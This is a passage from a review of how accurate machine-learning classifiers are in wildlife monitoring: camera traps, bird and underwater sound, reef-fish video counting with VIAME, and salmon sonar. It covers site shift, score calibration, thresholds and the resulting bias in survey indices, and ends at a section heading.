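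The adjusted version improved most at the cameras where BioCLIP 2 had done worst. At five of the 20 cameras, however, it was still less accurate than the model with no local training. On average, it was eight points below the version trained on all periods.

Jeon and colleagues nearly closed a similar gap at 50 other cameras. They raised the scores of rare or missing species, blended the old and new weights, or went back to an earlier version of the model. Choosing the best of these for each camera increased average accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%, compared with 87.0% for training on all periods. But they chose using labels from the period they were trying to predict, and an agency would not have those labels.

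An agency also has to decide when to retrain. In periods when retraining lowered accuracy, always retraining gave 65%, compared with 86% for leaving the model alone. In periods when retraining raised accuracy, it gave 90%, compared with 65% for leaving the model alone. Jeon and colleagues tried two automatic rules for deciding, one based on the model's confidence and the other on how different the new pictures looked. Both chose correctly less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing.

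### What StreamTrap leaves out

StreamTrap makes the task easier than it would be in the field. MegaDetector had already cropped the pictures to the animals, and Jeon and colleagues kept only pictures with a detection score above 0.8. The test therefore contains few empty pictures and none of the animals that MegaDetector missed.

They also gave the model a list of the species known to occur at each camera. When they removed the list at ten cameras, BioCLIP 2 had to choose from all 1,096 categories in the benchmark, and its accuracy fell from 82.5% to 37.8%. After local training, the adjusted version still reached 76.7%. An agency would normally have at least a regional species list, so its results should fall between those with the local list and those without.

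The main test omits any species with fewer than ten pictures in a period. Adding these species at the same ten cameras reduced accuracy to 73.1% for BioCLIP 2 without local training and to 66.8% for the version trained on all periods. Retraining can therefore make a classifier worse at recognizing rare species while improving its overall score, which is a particular concern when the images will inform a listing decision.

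The test sets also contained equal numbers of each species, so the scores do not measure precision on the real mix of species, and nobody can use the scores alone to calculate the error in a deer or wolf count.

### Cropping to the animal

Cropping the images removes most of the background, so the classifier should rely more on the animal. In the 2018 experiment by Beery and colleagues, cropping reduced the error rate from 41% to 20% at new cameras and from 19% to 8% at familiar ones. The error rate at new cameras was still more than twice as high as at familiar ones.

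Norman and colleagues found a similar improvement in Borneo. With training images from all five levels of disturbance, cropping raised the average F1 at new cameras from 0.47 to 0.77. But the detector missed some animals, especially those entering or leaving the frame with only a leg or tail showing. Counting these misses as errors reduced accuracy by about five percentage points. The share of animals in partial view could change if someone moved a camera closer to a trail.

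*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* shows how much the detector matters. It tested models on images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi that were not in the regional training data. Two models that find and name animals in a single step identified the species correctly in about 55% of images. The two-step system described earlier, which uses MegaDetector to find the animals first, was correct in 90%, even though its classifier was trained on the same regional images. The single-step models found no animal in about a quarter of the images, compared with 1.6% for MegaDetector.

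Detectors also report animals in empty pictures. In the British test by Fergus, the two-step system gave an animal label, most often "cat", to 848 of 2,857 pictures marked as empty (30%). The classifier had no "empty" category, so it labelled every crop it received. Fergus checked 48 of these pictures and found that at least five did contain an animal that people had missed. A newer classifier changed some of the labels, but the same 848 pictures still received an animal label.

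### Global and regional models

Google's SpeciesNet was trained on more than 65 million images and has over 2,000 labels. In the African test, it named the species correctly in 53% of images, compared with 90% for the regional two-step system. It found nearly all the animals but gave a species name in only 57% of images, and 94% of those names were correct. In most other cases it gave a broader label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo.

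Such caution is useful if a person will look at the picture next. If the agency counts species labels directly, it misses every animal that gets a broad label, and the share it misses can vary by habitat. SpeciesNet's accuracy was lowest in Malawian woodland, at 34%. A survey that relied on its species labels could therefore make woodland look emptier than savanna even if both had the same number of animals.

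In Britain, SpeciesNet named the exact species, or correctly reported an empty picture, in 59% of images. DeepFaune, a European classifier developed in France, scored 57%, and Fergus's regional version of it scored 89%. But DeepFaune has only one label for all squirrels and uses broad groups for many birds. When Fergus accepted these group labels as correct, DeepFaune scored 91%, the regional version stayed at 89%, and SpeciesNet rose to 73%. Regional training had mainly added the names that British users need, without making the model better at recognizing animals. Users need separate names for red and grey squirrels, for example, because the law protects the red and treats the grey as invasive.

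A classifier with more species labels can also make more kinds of error. The regional version labelled 407 roe deer images as fallow deer, a species that did not appear in the test set. An updated version reduced that to 126, but it wrongly labelled 242 images as muntjac, an invasive deer, and missed all three real muntjac images. In England and Wales, the closed seasons for roe and fallow bucks differ and muntjac have none, so errors like these could mislead an agency planning a cull.

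Fergus built the regional models in both tests and wrote the African study. He ran SpeciesNet with its default settings. Other settings might have produced more species names but also more errors. Independent tests would make the advantage of regional models more certain.

There is less evidence on general-purpose models. Across all StreamTrap cameras, CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that matches images with text, averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 84% for BioCLIP 2. Both models had the list of local species. Because CLIP is old, this result is only weak evidence about current multimodal models.

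### How much local training data helps

Labelling more pictures from the same places may add little. When Fergus retrained his British classifier on 10% of its training images, about 150 per category on average, its F1 on outside images was 0.838, compared with 0.839 when he used all of them. Starting from a newer version of DeepFaune improved accuracy by about two percentage points, but the gain disappeared on a smaller set of images from contributors with no known overlap with his archive.

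In *Improving AI performance in wildlife monitoring through species and environment-specific training*, Okuley, Aiello and colleagues (2025) chose training images to address specific failures. They tested a classifier for desert bighorn sheep on 95,547 images from 36 water sources in the Mojave and Sonoran deserts, five of them new to the model. It was 21% more accurate than a general classifier, but it still missed 37% of the sheep images. They retrained it with images representing the various sites, then retrained it again with added images taken in extreme conditions.

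The first retraining gave the best overall accuracy, about 89%, with only slightly lower accuracy at new sites. Lundeberg (2025) reports in *Wildlife researchers train AI to better identify animal species* that it needed 10,000 training images, a small number compared with similar models. But each retraining increased the false-positive rate. The last two columns below apply the measured rates to an invented survey of 10,000 pictures, 1,000 of which contain sheep.

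| Version | Sheep images missed | False-positive rate | Detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.9% | 2.9% | 889 | 71% |
| Site images added | 6.2% | 15.2% | 2,308 | 41% |
| Extreme conditions added | 4.7% | 24.0% | 3,110 | 31% |

If an agency switched to the first retrained version partway through a survey series, sheep detections would rise to 2.6 times their earlier level with no change in the number of sheep. The new version would also make 1,432 errors in total instead of 627, because most pictures in this survey contain no sheep. If the number of sheep pictures then halved, the new version's detections would fall by only 17%, compared with 34% for the original.

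If people checked every detection, the retrained version would be the better choice. Reviewers would look at 2,308 pictures instead of 889, but would find 938 of the 1,000 sheep pictures instead of 631.

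## Experiments with bird and underwater sound classifiers

Sound classifiers also lose accuracy at new sites, partly because the recordings they are trained on differ from those agencies make. Developers train largely on birdwatchers' recordings because they can download them in large numbers from Xeno-Canto, a public archive. A birdwatcher usually points a microphone at a single bird singing nearby. An agency's recorder stays in one place for days or months and picks up sound from every direction, including distant birds, several birds singing at once, insects, wind and traffic. Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, warn that this mismatch can make a classifier less reliable in the field.

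BirdNET, one of the most widely used classifiers, covers more than 6,500 bird species. *Optimisation of passive acoustic bird surveys* explains that BirdNET divides a recording into three-second clips and gives each species it predicts in a clip a score from 0.01 to 1. Its accuracy varies by region. In *A global assessment of BirdNET performance*, precision ranged from 57% to 71% across continents and recall from 24% to 52%. A measure combining the two was highest in North America, Oceania and Europe and lowest in Africa and Asia. The recording mismatch explains only part of this variation, because BirdNET also covers the species of some regions better than others.

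A classifier's loss of accuracy in a new region is easy to overstate. In *SEABAD*, Zabidi, Idris and Idris (2026) used BirdNET to decide whether each of 5,000 short clips contained any bird. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 99.6% for models trained on clips from the same collection. Zabidi and colleagues attribute the gap to BirdNET's mostly temperate training data. But only the clips with birds came from Southeast Asia. The clips without birds came from six other archives, mostly temperate or global, and the published precision and recall imply that BirdNET wrongly reported a bird in about 43% of them. Unfamiliar tropical birds cannot explain these false detections, which make up about 70% of BirdNET's errors. The models trained on the collection may also have learned to tell the archives apart instead of recognizing birds.

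### Bird calls at increasing distances

In *Bird-Call Recognition Across Distance*, Gharibyan and Krishnamachari (2026) tested the effect of distance. They took a ten-second excerpt for each of 20 species found around Los Angeles, silenced everything between the calls and set all the calls to the same digital volume. On a quiet August morning, they played the excerpts through a loudspeaker and recorded them at seven distances from 1 to 48 feet (0.3 to 15 metres). They then ran BirdNET on the recordings and scored only the clips they knew contained a call.

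The calls became fainter and lost some of their high frequencies. On average, recorded power was 11 decibels lower at 4 feet than at 1 foot, and 44 decibels lower at 48 feet. In the recordings clear enough to measure, the top of a typical call's frequency range was 109 to 360 hertz lower at 4 to 36 feet than at 1 foot, but the drop did not increase steadily with distance. Only one of the 20 recordings from 48 feet was clear enough to measure.

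BirdNET still ranked the correct species first in at least 19 of the 20 recordings at every distance up to 24 feet. Without the location, it did so in 18 recordings at 36 feet and 16 at 48 feet. With the location, which lets BirdNET exclude unlikely species, it did so in 19 at 36 feet and 18 at 48 feet. But its average score for the correct species fell from 0.78 at 1 foot to 0.33 at 48 feet, so an agency that accepted only scores above 0.5 would discard many distant calls that BirdNET had identified correctly.

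The experiment used only one excerpt per species, with one bird calling at a time, and did not measure false detections. Recorders in a forest also pick up birds from much further than 15 metres. Gharibyan and Krishnamachari describe an earlier playback test of three species at distances of 10 to 150 metres, in which BirdNET's average recall was 92% up to 50 metres and 35% beyond that.

Detection distance affects a count because a recorder surveys a circle around itself. If a classifier can detect a species up to 50 metres away, it covers about 0.8 hectares. If traffic noise or a worn microphone reduces that distance to 40 metres, it covers 36% less, and the number of birds detected will fall by roughly as much. Other studies reviewed by Gharibyan and Krishnamachari found that habitat, weather and seasonal vegetation also affect how well calls carry, so an index could fall between early spring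 and summer just because the trees have come into leaf.

### Overconfident and underconfident scores

The drop in BirdNET's scores with distance is an example of poor score calibration. A classifier is overconfident if it is right less often than its scores imply, for example if only six in ten of its detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. It is underconfident if it is right more often than its scores imply. At a given threshold, overconfidence lets more false detections into a count, and underconfidence leaves out more real ones.

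Schwinger and colleagues measured this for four bird-sound models on eight sets of recordings from BirdSet, a public benchmark. The recordings came from fixed recorders, and experts had labelled the birds in them. The researchers left out BirdNET because its training data included some of the test recordings.

They sorted each model's predictions into 15 bins by score and calculated

miscalibration = Σ (n_b / n)(c_b − a_b)

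where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, n is the total number, c_b is the average score in the bin and a_b is the share of its predictions that were correct. A positive result means the model is overconfident overall, and a negative one means it is underconfident. The results below are in percentage points.

| Model | All recordings together | Range across the eight sets |
|---|---|---|
| AudioProtoPNet | +4.4 | −7 to +14 |
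| BirdMAE | +7.0 | −3 to +19 |
| ConvNeXt | −1.1 | −24 to −2 |
| Perch v2 | −0.9 | −22 to −1 |

Perch v2, a Google model that covers almost 15,000 kinds of sound, seems nearly perfect when all recordings are combined, but its error on one set of recordings was 22 points. The combined figure probably looks better because most species are absent from most sites, which adds many easy cases where a score near zero is correct. AudioProtoPNet was the best of the four at ranking clips with a species above clips without it, but its scores were worse calibrated than Perch's.

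Calibration also varied widely between species, even those with similar numbers of calls. At low scores, AudioProtoPNet and BirdMAE were more overconfident about rare species than common ones. Rare species appeared better calibrated on average, but Schwinger and colleagues caution that this may be because there were so few examples. A model that gave every clip a score near zero would also have a small average error for a species that is almost never present.

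### Repairing the scores

Schwinger and colleagues then tried to correct the scores with Platt scaling, which leaves the model unchanged. The model's original score for a species is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is its raw output for that species. Platt scaling replaces z with z/T + b. Dividing by T makes the scores more or less extreme, and adding b moves them all up or down.

The researchers chose T and b for each species using labels from the first ten minutes of each set of recordings. In one tropical set, this reduced AudioProtoPNet's error from 11.7 points to −0.5. In another set, it reduced Perch's error from −15.9 to −2.2 but barely changed ConvNeXt's, which went from −16.1 to −15.5. Using settings from a different site was riskier. In the second set, it changed AudioProtoPNet's error from −1.2 to −12.4.

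The correction may be less complete than these figures suggest, because overconfidence at some scores can cancel out underconfidence at others. Ten minutes of recording may also contain no calls from a rare species, in which case there are no real calls on which to check the model's scores for that species.

Sajja, van Merriënboer and colleagues (*Beyond Discrimination*, 2026) looked for a way to correct classifier scores without local labels. They fitted Platt scaling for 1,147 species in a worldwide collection of recordings, then applied the average parameters to recordings from eastern Australia and the northeastern United States. They weighted all score bins equally when measuring calibration, so that the many near-zero scores would not dominate the result.

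BirdNET's error fell from 28 to 23 points in Australia and from 17 to 8 in the United States. Perch's fell from 55 to about 32 in Australia and from 61 to 22 in the United States. Perch's initial error was high because its training divides confidence among all species, and its raw outputs therefore do not work as separate probabilities for each one. Its error in the BirdSet test was less than one point, so the result can depend heavily on the measure and the recordings.

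Sajja and colleagues also combined the corrected scores with a model of where and when each species is likely to occur. If a is the probability from the sound, g is the probability from the place and week, and p is the average of g across all sites, the combined probability is

ag(1 − p) / [ag(1 − p) + (1 − a)(1 − g)p]

For example, suppose the sound gives an 80% probability of an owl, but the place and week give only 10%, compared with an average of 30% across all sites. The combined probability is about 51%. This method reduced BirdNET's calibration error to 4 points in Australia and 3 in the United States. But in Australia, the top-ranked species was present in 60% of clips with birds, down from 67% without it.

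Local labels can do harm if there are too few. In the US recordings, 26% of species had fewer than 20 labelled examples. For many of these, fitting Platt scaling to the local labels reversed the scores, so clips that sounded more like the species got a lower probability.

### One threshold at several sites

Suppose an agency uses the same confidence threshold to look for the same bird at four marshes. With the invented figures below, the precision of its detections ranges from 38% to 97%.

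| Marsh | Clips with the bird | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many birds | 10% | 60% | 0.2% | 97% |
| Few birds | 1% | 60% | 0.2% | 75% |
| Few birds, mostly far from the recorder | 1% | 30% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Few birds, and a frog that sounds similar | 1% | 60% | 1% | 38% |

Precision is lower at the second marsh only because the bird is rarer. At the third, distance also reduces recall, and at the fourth, the frog raises the false-positive rate. To get the same precision everywhere, the agency would need a different threshold at each marsh.

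Calibrating the scores at the first marsh would not solve the problem. Suppose 80% of the clips that score 0.8 there contain the bird, which is odds of 4 to 1. The odds that a random clip contains the bird are 11 times lower at the second marsh, so a clip with the same score there has odds of 4 to 11, or about a 27% chance of containing the bird.

Field studies show that thresholds also need to differ between species. In *Living Together, Singing Together*, a study of tropical wrens, a BirdNET detection needed a score of 0.603 to have a 90% chance of being correct for the buff-breasted wren, but only 0.428 for the thrush-like wren. Singer (2024), in *Aggregated time series features boost species specific*, analysed 5,760 hours of recordings from 60 sites. A single strict threshold gave at least 90% precision for 48% of the 61 species. Separate thresholds for each species based on BirdNET's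 scores alone did so for 31%, and thresholds optimized for each species using more information did so for 70%.

A single threshold can still be useful. *BirdNET can be as good as experts for acoustic bird monitoring* reports good results at one site in a southern German city after BirdNET's settings were adjusted, and suggests extra checks on uncommon species. Agencies that can check more detections could set a threshold for each species at each site, using the protocol in *Enhancing Avian Sound Recognition Models Detection Precision via Logistic Regression* by Shackleton, Passos and Macleod.

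### Recordings with none of the classifier's species

In *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections*, Saeed, Mikhaylov and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognize 24 kinds of birds and frogs from Puerto Rico, then ran it on 720 ten-second clips from a savanna in Zimbabwe. None of the 24 occurs there, so the network's top label was wrong for every clip.

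The mismatch did show in the classifier's confidence scores. The median top score was 0.82 on Puerto Rican clips it had not trained on and 0.19 on the Zimbabwean clips. The top score exceeded 0.5 for 83% of the Puerto Rican clips and 0.1% of the Zimbabwean ones. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed almost every false detection, and an agency that tracked the scores could have seen that something was wrong.

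Other differences probably made the mismatch easier to see. Every Puerto Rican clip had a labelled call at its centre, while many of the Zimbabwean clips may have contained no bird or frog. The Zimbabwean recordings had no sound above 12 kilohertz, although the network had trained on frequencies up to 16 kilohertz. The researchers also averaged five versions of the network for the Zimbabwean scores, which lowers the top score when the versions disagree.

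High scores do not show that a classifier is working properly. When Saeed and colleagues ran BirdNET on recordings from a zoo in Abu Dhabi, it made 517 detections, all with scores of at least 0.5, of nine species that are unlikely to live wild there in July. Of these, 466 were of tawny owls, with scores as high as 0.999. Nobody has identified the sounds, which may have come from captive owls or other zoo animals, such as hippos. BirdNET was right about any that came from captive tawny owls, but those detections would still not belong in a count of wild birds.

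BirdNET's location filter let these detections through at its default setting, but a stricter setting removed them. A location filter can't remove false detections of a species that lives in the area, which may be the species an agency is looking for. Even a few false detections can distort a species list. In a simulation by Saeed and colleagues, adding 2% more detections at random raised the number of species recorded from 40 to 67.

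The same study shows that random splits make sound classifiers look better than they are, as they do with camera-trap classifiers. A simple classifier of very short slices of sound was 70% accurate when the researchers split the slices at random between the training and test sets, but only 41% accurate when they kept all the slices from each recording in the same set.

### Ship detection at new hydrophone stations

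*When Big Data Becomes a Curse* (Spadon, Renaud and Aravindan, 2026) compared random splits with splits by station, using recordings from hydrophones (underwater microphones) at 20 stations off Atlantic Canada. The classifiers were trained to tell whether any ship had reported its position within 50 kilometres of the hydrophone during a recording of about 11 minutes. They were not detecting animals, so the results are only indirect evidence about right whale detectors. A ship 50 kilometres away may be too faint to hear, and some vessels do not report their positions, so the classifiers were not necessarily detecting audible ships either.

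Spadon and colleagues used 54,507 of the full archive's 908,072 recordings for the test. They reduced each recording to five numbers, such as its loudness and how evenly its sound was spread across frequencies. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random recording with a reported ship a higher score than a random recording without one. Guessing would give an ROC-AUC of 0.5.

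| Test recordings | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.661 |
| From stations not in the training data | 0.612 |
| From the same stations in another season | 0.603 |
| From a region not in the training data | 0.601 |

The classifier was weak in every test, but the random split still made it look better than the split by station did, by 0.049 (95% interval 0.040 to 0.056). Another complex model had a similar gap, while the gap for a simpler one was only about 0.01.

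Training on recordings from a station did not help the classifier much when the test recordings from that station came from another season. New equipment could be part of the reason, because 17 of the 18 stations with recordings from both seasons had changed to a different hydrophone model. The share of recordings with a reported ship ranged from 0.5% to 99.8% across the stations, so a single threshold would give very different precision at different stations.

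Spadon and colleagues acknowledge that, despite its title, their study did not show that more data lowers performance. When they trained the classifier on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available stations, its ROC-AUC at new stations was 0.598, 0.614, 0.609 and 0.616. These differences are too small and uncertain to show a trend. They argue that more recordings from the same stations cannot replace recordings from new ones, but they did not test this by comparing the two using the same total number of recordings.

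## Experiments with underwater video and sonar

Fish on video can block one another from view, so software that counts well when few fish are present may fail on a crowded reef. NOAA has tested this with footage from G-FISHER, the reef-fish survey that supplies counts for snapper and grouper assessments in the US Gulf. G-FISHER combines three older surveys, one dating from the early 1990s.

Each year, crews lower cameras baited with squid to the seabed at about 2,000 places between Texas and the Florida Keys. People need about a year to review the resulting 1,000 hours of video, according to NOAA Fisheries, which hopes software will cut this to a few months. The delay holds up the assessments that use the counts. *Estimating precision and accuracy of automated video post-processing* (Prior, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) reports that scientists had used the survey in 28 assessments of 19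 species by 2023.

Martin, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *SEAMAP/GFISHER Reef Fish Video Survey*, calculated an abundance index for red snapper in the western Gulf by fitting a statistical model to each video's MaxN, the highest number of red snapper counted in a single frame. The model adjusts for depth and for whether the camera landed on a reef, so that sampling more reef sites in a year does not inflate that year's index. The index rose from 0.38 fish per video in 2006 to 6.09 in 2018, and was 4.19 in 2023.

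### How VIAME counts fish

NOAA's counting software, VIAME, is an open-source program developed with the company Kitware. It first draws a box around anything in a frame that resembles a fish and gives the box a detection score. A classifier then scores the box for each species. VIAME has one classifier for large boxes and another for small ones, and it labels boxes under 1,000 square pixels only as "unknown fish".

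A tracker joins the boxes from successive frames into a track that should follow one fish. The track's score for a species is

(0.1 + 0.9D) × Σ d_t c_t / Σ d_t

where d_t is the detection score in frame t, c_t is the species score in that frame and D is the average detection score. Frames with a clear view of the fish therefore count for more. Suppose a snapper has a detection score of 0.9 and a species score of 0.8 in one frame, then turns away and gets 0.5 and 0.4 in the next. The track's score is 0.48, so a threshold of 0.7 would remove the fish from both frames.

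The software discards tracks below the threshold, counts the remaining tracks of each species in every frame and takes the largest count as MaxN. At five frames per second, a 25-minute video has 7,500 frames. On a busy reef, a false detection changes MaxN only if it occurs in a frame that already has the highest count for that species, but at an empty site it changes MaxN from zero to one.

### Comparing the software with human readers

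Prior and colleagues borrowed their measures of accuracy from fish ageing. Scientists estimate a fish's age by counting yearly layers in an otolith, a small structure in its ear, and check the result by comparing different readers' counts. Prior and colleagues treated VIAME as a second reader. They measured how often its count matched the human count exactly or came within one or two fish. They also calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the two counts divided by their average. If a person counts ten fish and the software counts eight, the coefficient is 16%. Fish-ageing laboratories have usually accepted up to about 10%.

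The test used 280 videos from the western Gulf in 2021. The latest version of the software had been trained on about 604,000 labelled fish images in 146 categories. Only seven of the 23 species tested had a coefficient below 25%, and two of those were below 10%. The table gives the best-fitting line for three species, where N is the human count.

| Species | Software's count | Variation explained (r²) | Videos within one fish |
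|---|---|---|---|
| Red snapper | 0.7N + 1 | 94% | 79% |
| Scamp (a grouper) | 0.37N + 0.86 | 38% | 81% |
| Vermilion snapper | 0.12N + 1.9 | 40% | 54% |

The software did slightly better on scamp than on red snapper by the last measure, even though its scamp counts followed the human counts much less closely. The measure is lenient for a species that people usually see in ones and twos, because an error of one fish may be half the count. The researchers also left out videos in which the software found none of the species, so these figures exclude its complete misses.

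More training images helped some species much more than others. The number of labelled vermilion snapper more than quadrupled between two versions of the software, but exact agreement improved by less than four percentage points. Prior and colleagues judged the red snapper counts reliable up to about ten fish per frame. Since 244 of the 280 videos had no more than that, they suggested automating most red snapper counts in the western Gulf, with people checking the results.

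That limit fell to three fish for red snapper in a larger test. In *Optimizing and Gauging Model Performance with Metrics*, Prior, Campbell and colleagues used 1,219 videos from 2019 and 2021, including some from the eastern Gulf. The software's counts matched the human count exactly in 32% of videos and came within one fish in 68%. Exact agreement was about twice as high in the west as in the east. The software had been trained on more western footage, but the west also has murkier water, so the training data may not explain the whole difference.

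In its 2026 evaluation, NOAA tested a newer version, trained on about 737,000 images, on 357 videos from 2024. Acharya and colleagues compared total counts for ten species, five of which appear below.

| Species | Human count | Software, threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red snapper | 947 | 1,097 | 905 | 711 |
| Gray triggerfish | 276 | 344 | 307 | 271 |
| Vermilion snapper | 1,526 | 722 | 538 | 384 |
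| Gray snapper | 377 | 153 | 113 | 77 |
| Greater amberjack | 258 | 84 | 47 | 22 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the software's red snapper total was only 4% below the human count, but it was 16% too high at 0.6 and 25% too low at 0.8. A total can also look accurate because errors at different sites cancel out. For all ten species together, the software counted 2,472 fish at 0.7, compared with 4,303 by hand. It was usually right when a species was absent. When a species was present, it gave the exact count in 33% of cases and came within one fish in 71%.

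The human counts were probably a good standard for the comparison. A second expert checked 10% of them and agreed with 97% of those, although they knew that someone had already read the video. The software was also slower, averaging 167 minutes per video, compared with 36 for a person. An agency could solve that problem by running more computers, but that would not make the counts more accurate.

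### Undercounting on crowded reefs

VIAME tends to miss a larger share of fish where there are more of them, which can distort a percentage trend in a way that missing a constant share would not. Fish in a school swim behind one another, the software may draw a single box around two of them, and a track may jump from one fish to another when their paths cross.

The lines from the first test show how this flattens an index. The table applies them to three human counts.

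| Human count | Software's red snapper count | Share counted | Software's vermilion snapper count | Share counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 3.1 | 31% |
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 4.3 | 22% |
| 40 | 29 | 73% | 6.7 | 17% |

If the number of fish at every site fell from 40 to 20, the red snapper index would fall by 48%, close to the true 50%, but the vermilion snapper index would fall by only 36%. The vermilion snapper index would also rise too little during a recovery, increasing by 39% if the number of fish doubled from 10 to 20.

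Fisheries scientists call an index "hyperstable" if it stays high while the stock declines. If vermilion snapper halved, the 20% catch rule from the earlier red snapper example would let the fleet take about 26% of the remaining fish. The decline itself would cause this error by changing the share of fish that the software counts, even if the water and equipment stayed the same.

The true flattening may be smaller than these lines suggest. The vermilion snapper line fits the data loosely. Leaving out videos with no automated detections also raised the software's average at sites with few fish, which makes the line too flat.

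If an agency reversed the line to estimate the human count as (A − 1.9) / 0.12, where A is the software's vermilion snapper count, each extra detection would add more than eight fish to the estimate. The line can also change between places and years. For red snapper, each additional fish in the human count added 0.7 to the software's count in the first test, while the line fitted in the larger test implies an increase of only about 0.37.

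### Water, light and habitat

An early version of the software mistook clouds of sediment for fish, though further training greatly reduced these errors. In the larger red snapper test, exact agreement was highest in the clearest water, but false detections were least common in the murkiest. Prior and colleagues suggest this is because murky water hides the reef and leaves a plain background. Complex habitats such as boulder fields had more false detections. Some fish also blend into the reef. Lionfish look so much like soft coral that more than tripling their training images improved exact agreement by less than two percentage points.

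Acharya and colleagues found that poor visibility, artificial reefs and a larger number of species all made an exact count less likely. But all the tested conditions combined explained only about 3% of the variation in whether the software was right, so NOAA could not use them to pick out the videos that most need checking.

Light fades with depth, and the western survey works down to about 150 metres. Neither team reported separately how depth affected the software. Human readers reject a video if it is too dark, too murky or out of focus, or if something blocks more than half the view. Martin and colleagues leave such videos out of the index. Software would still return a count for them, often zero, so an agency that stopped screening videos could mistake murky water for a scarcity of fish that season.

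The survey has changed cameras several times, which can also affect the classifications because VIAME classifies fish partly by their size in pixels. If a new lens made fish appear half as long and half as tall, a fish that had covered 3,600 pixels would cover 900, and the software would label it "unknown fish" instead of snapper.

### Use in stock assessments

The published evidence suggests that people count the fish for stock assessments in the Gulf, with software as an aid. SEDAR (2025), the process that reviews fish stock assessments in the southeastern United States, included G-FISHER video among the possible indices for its latest red snapper assessment. In their paper for that assessment, Martin and colleagues describe video readings and do not mention automated counts. Acharya and colleagues describe their 2026 test as an evaluation before full implementation.

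VIAME may have had a more direct role elsewhere. NOAA Fisheries' *Automated Analysis of Underwater Imagery*, a report on the agency's 2014–2018 image-analysis programme, lists it in the workflow for assessments of Alaskan pollock, northeastern scallops and Hawaiian bottomfish. But people also use VIAME to label images by hand, so this does not establish that unchecked counts entered the assessments.

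### Salmon counts from river sonar

Agencies count migrating salmon with imaging sonar, which works at night and in water too murky for ordinary cameras. It turns the echoes from an array of sound beams into grainy video. The sonar points across the river, and technicians count the fish that cross the middle of the picture in each direction. Agencies subtract the downstream count from the upstream count to help estimate escapement, the number of salmon that return to spawn, and use that estimate in setting fishing quotas.

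In *The Caltech Fish Counting Dataset*, Kay, Kulits and colleagues (2022) tested whether software trained at one site could count salmon at others. They trained it on 15 days of footage from the left bank of Alaska's Kenai River, then tested it on another day from the same bank and on footage from four other sites, including Alaska's Nushagak River and Washington's Elwha River. Their error measure adds the miscounts in both directions, whether too high or too low, and divides by the true number of crossings. They considered an error of 10% or less comparable to human experts.

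| Site | Basic version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Kenai, left bank (training site) | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| Kenai, right bank | 11.8% | 3.7% |
| Kenai, side channel | 53.0% | 12.8% |
| Nushagak | 14.0% | 8.6% |
| Elwha | 32.3% | 21.3% |

In the side channel, the basic version mistook parts of the riverbed for fish and missed real fish. On the Elwha, sediment and other noise produced many false detections, yet the software mostly undercounted. Tracks of real fish merged with false detections and ended before they reached the counting line.

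The improved version also received a copy of each frame with the average background subtracted, and another showing what had changed since the previous frame. This made moving fish stand out from the riverbed, but it could erase a fish that stayed still. When Kay and colleagues replaced the software's boxes with hand-drawn ones, the tracker counted well at almost every site, so most of the error at new sites came from detecting the fish rather than tracking them.

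Such models performed worse when the researchers put them to use. *CFC26* (Van Horn, Stathatos and colleagues, 2026) reports larger drops in performance at sites that differed more from the training river. It also reports that the original labels were incomplete. New annotators found 55% more fish tracks in the Kenai side channel, so the 2022 errors for that site were measured against a count that was too low.

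Van Horn and colleagues built a new test with 11 sites on nine rivers from Alaska to northern California. Test clips always came from later dates than training clips from the same site. The researchers trained one model on all the sites and others with the site being tested left out. These are the errors at six of the sites:

| Site | Site included in training | Site left out |
|---|---|---|
| Kenai, right bank | 2.9% | 2.5% |
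| Nushagak | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Klamath | 5.4% | 17.5% |
| Elwha | 14.7% | 26.5% |
| Mad | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Eel | 80.0% | 100.0% |

Training on local footage helped a lot on California's Mad River but much less on the nearby Eel, where the fish looked tiny because the sonar covered about 42 metres of water. More labels may not solve that problem, and a shorter range might help more. These results are rough, since each comes from a single training run and some sites had little footage. On the Dungeness in Washington, for example, leaving the site out of training raised the error from zero to 80%, but the entire dataset for that river contains only eight fish tracks.

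Total error can hide a bias in escapement. Suppose 100 salmon swim upstream and 20 swim back down, a net passage of 80. If the software misses ten in each direction, the total error is 17% and the net count is still 80. If it misses 20 going upstream and none going down, the total error is the same, but the net count falls to 60. Van Horn and colleagues found that the software usually undercounted in the main direction of travel. On the Klamath, this undercount was about 5% when the training data included local footage and 16% when it didn't. An agency using the model trained without local footage could conclude that too few salmon had returned and restrict fishing unnecessarily.

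Both datasets also leave out most of what a sonar records. The researchers cut their clips around known fish, but most of the original footage for the 2022 dataset contained no fish. False detections in that empty footage would add to a season's count, and the published error rates do not include them.

### Adapting to a new river

Labelling fish frame by frame is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to adapt the software with unlabelled footage from the new site. *Align and Distill* describes a method that starts with two copies of a detector trained on labelled footage. One copy, the "teacher", scores possible fish in the new footage. The other, the "student", learns to give the same scores when parts of the image are altered or covered. The student also keeps training on the old labelled footage, which helps keep it from learning the teacher's mistakes.

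*Align and Distill* (2024) tested the method by adapting a model from the main Kenai site to the side channel. On a 100-point measure of detection, the adapted model came within 0.9 points of one trained with labels from the channel. The test did not measure fish counts, and the new training footage covered only two days. It is therefore unclear whether the method would remain accurate through a season in which water levels and sediment change.

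Another approach is to make mistakes easier for people to correct. In *Teach a Molmo2Fish*, van Brunt, Kay and Beery (2026) adapted a model that takes both video and text, so that a user can type a correction, such as an instruction to remove a false track. The model tracked fish well but followed specific corrections less reliably. The training and test clips came from the same four locations, so the results do not show how it would perform on a new river.

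Fisheries staff have begun using computer vision to speed up salmon counts, according to van Brunt and colleagues, but Van Horn and colleagues report that the work is still mostly manual. The software can flag likely fish for reviewers, who must then remove false detections and search the remaining footage for fish it missed.

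## Comparisons of ecological estimates from machine and expert labels

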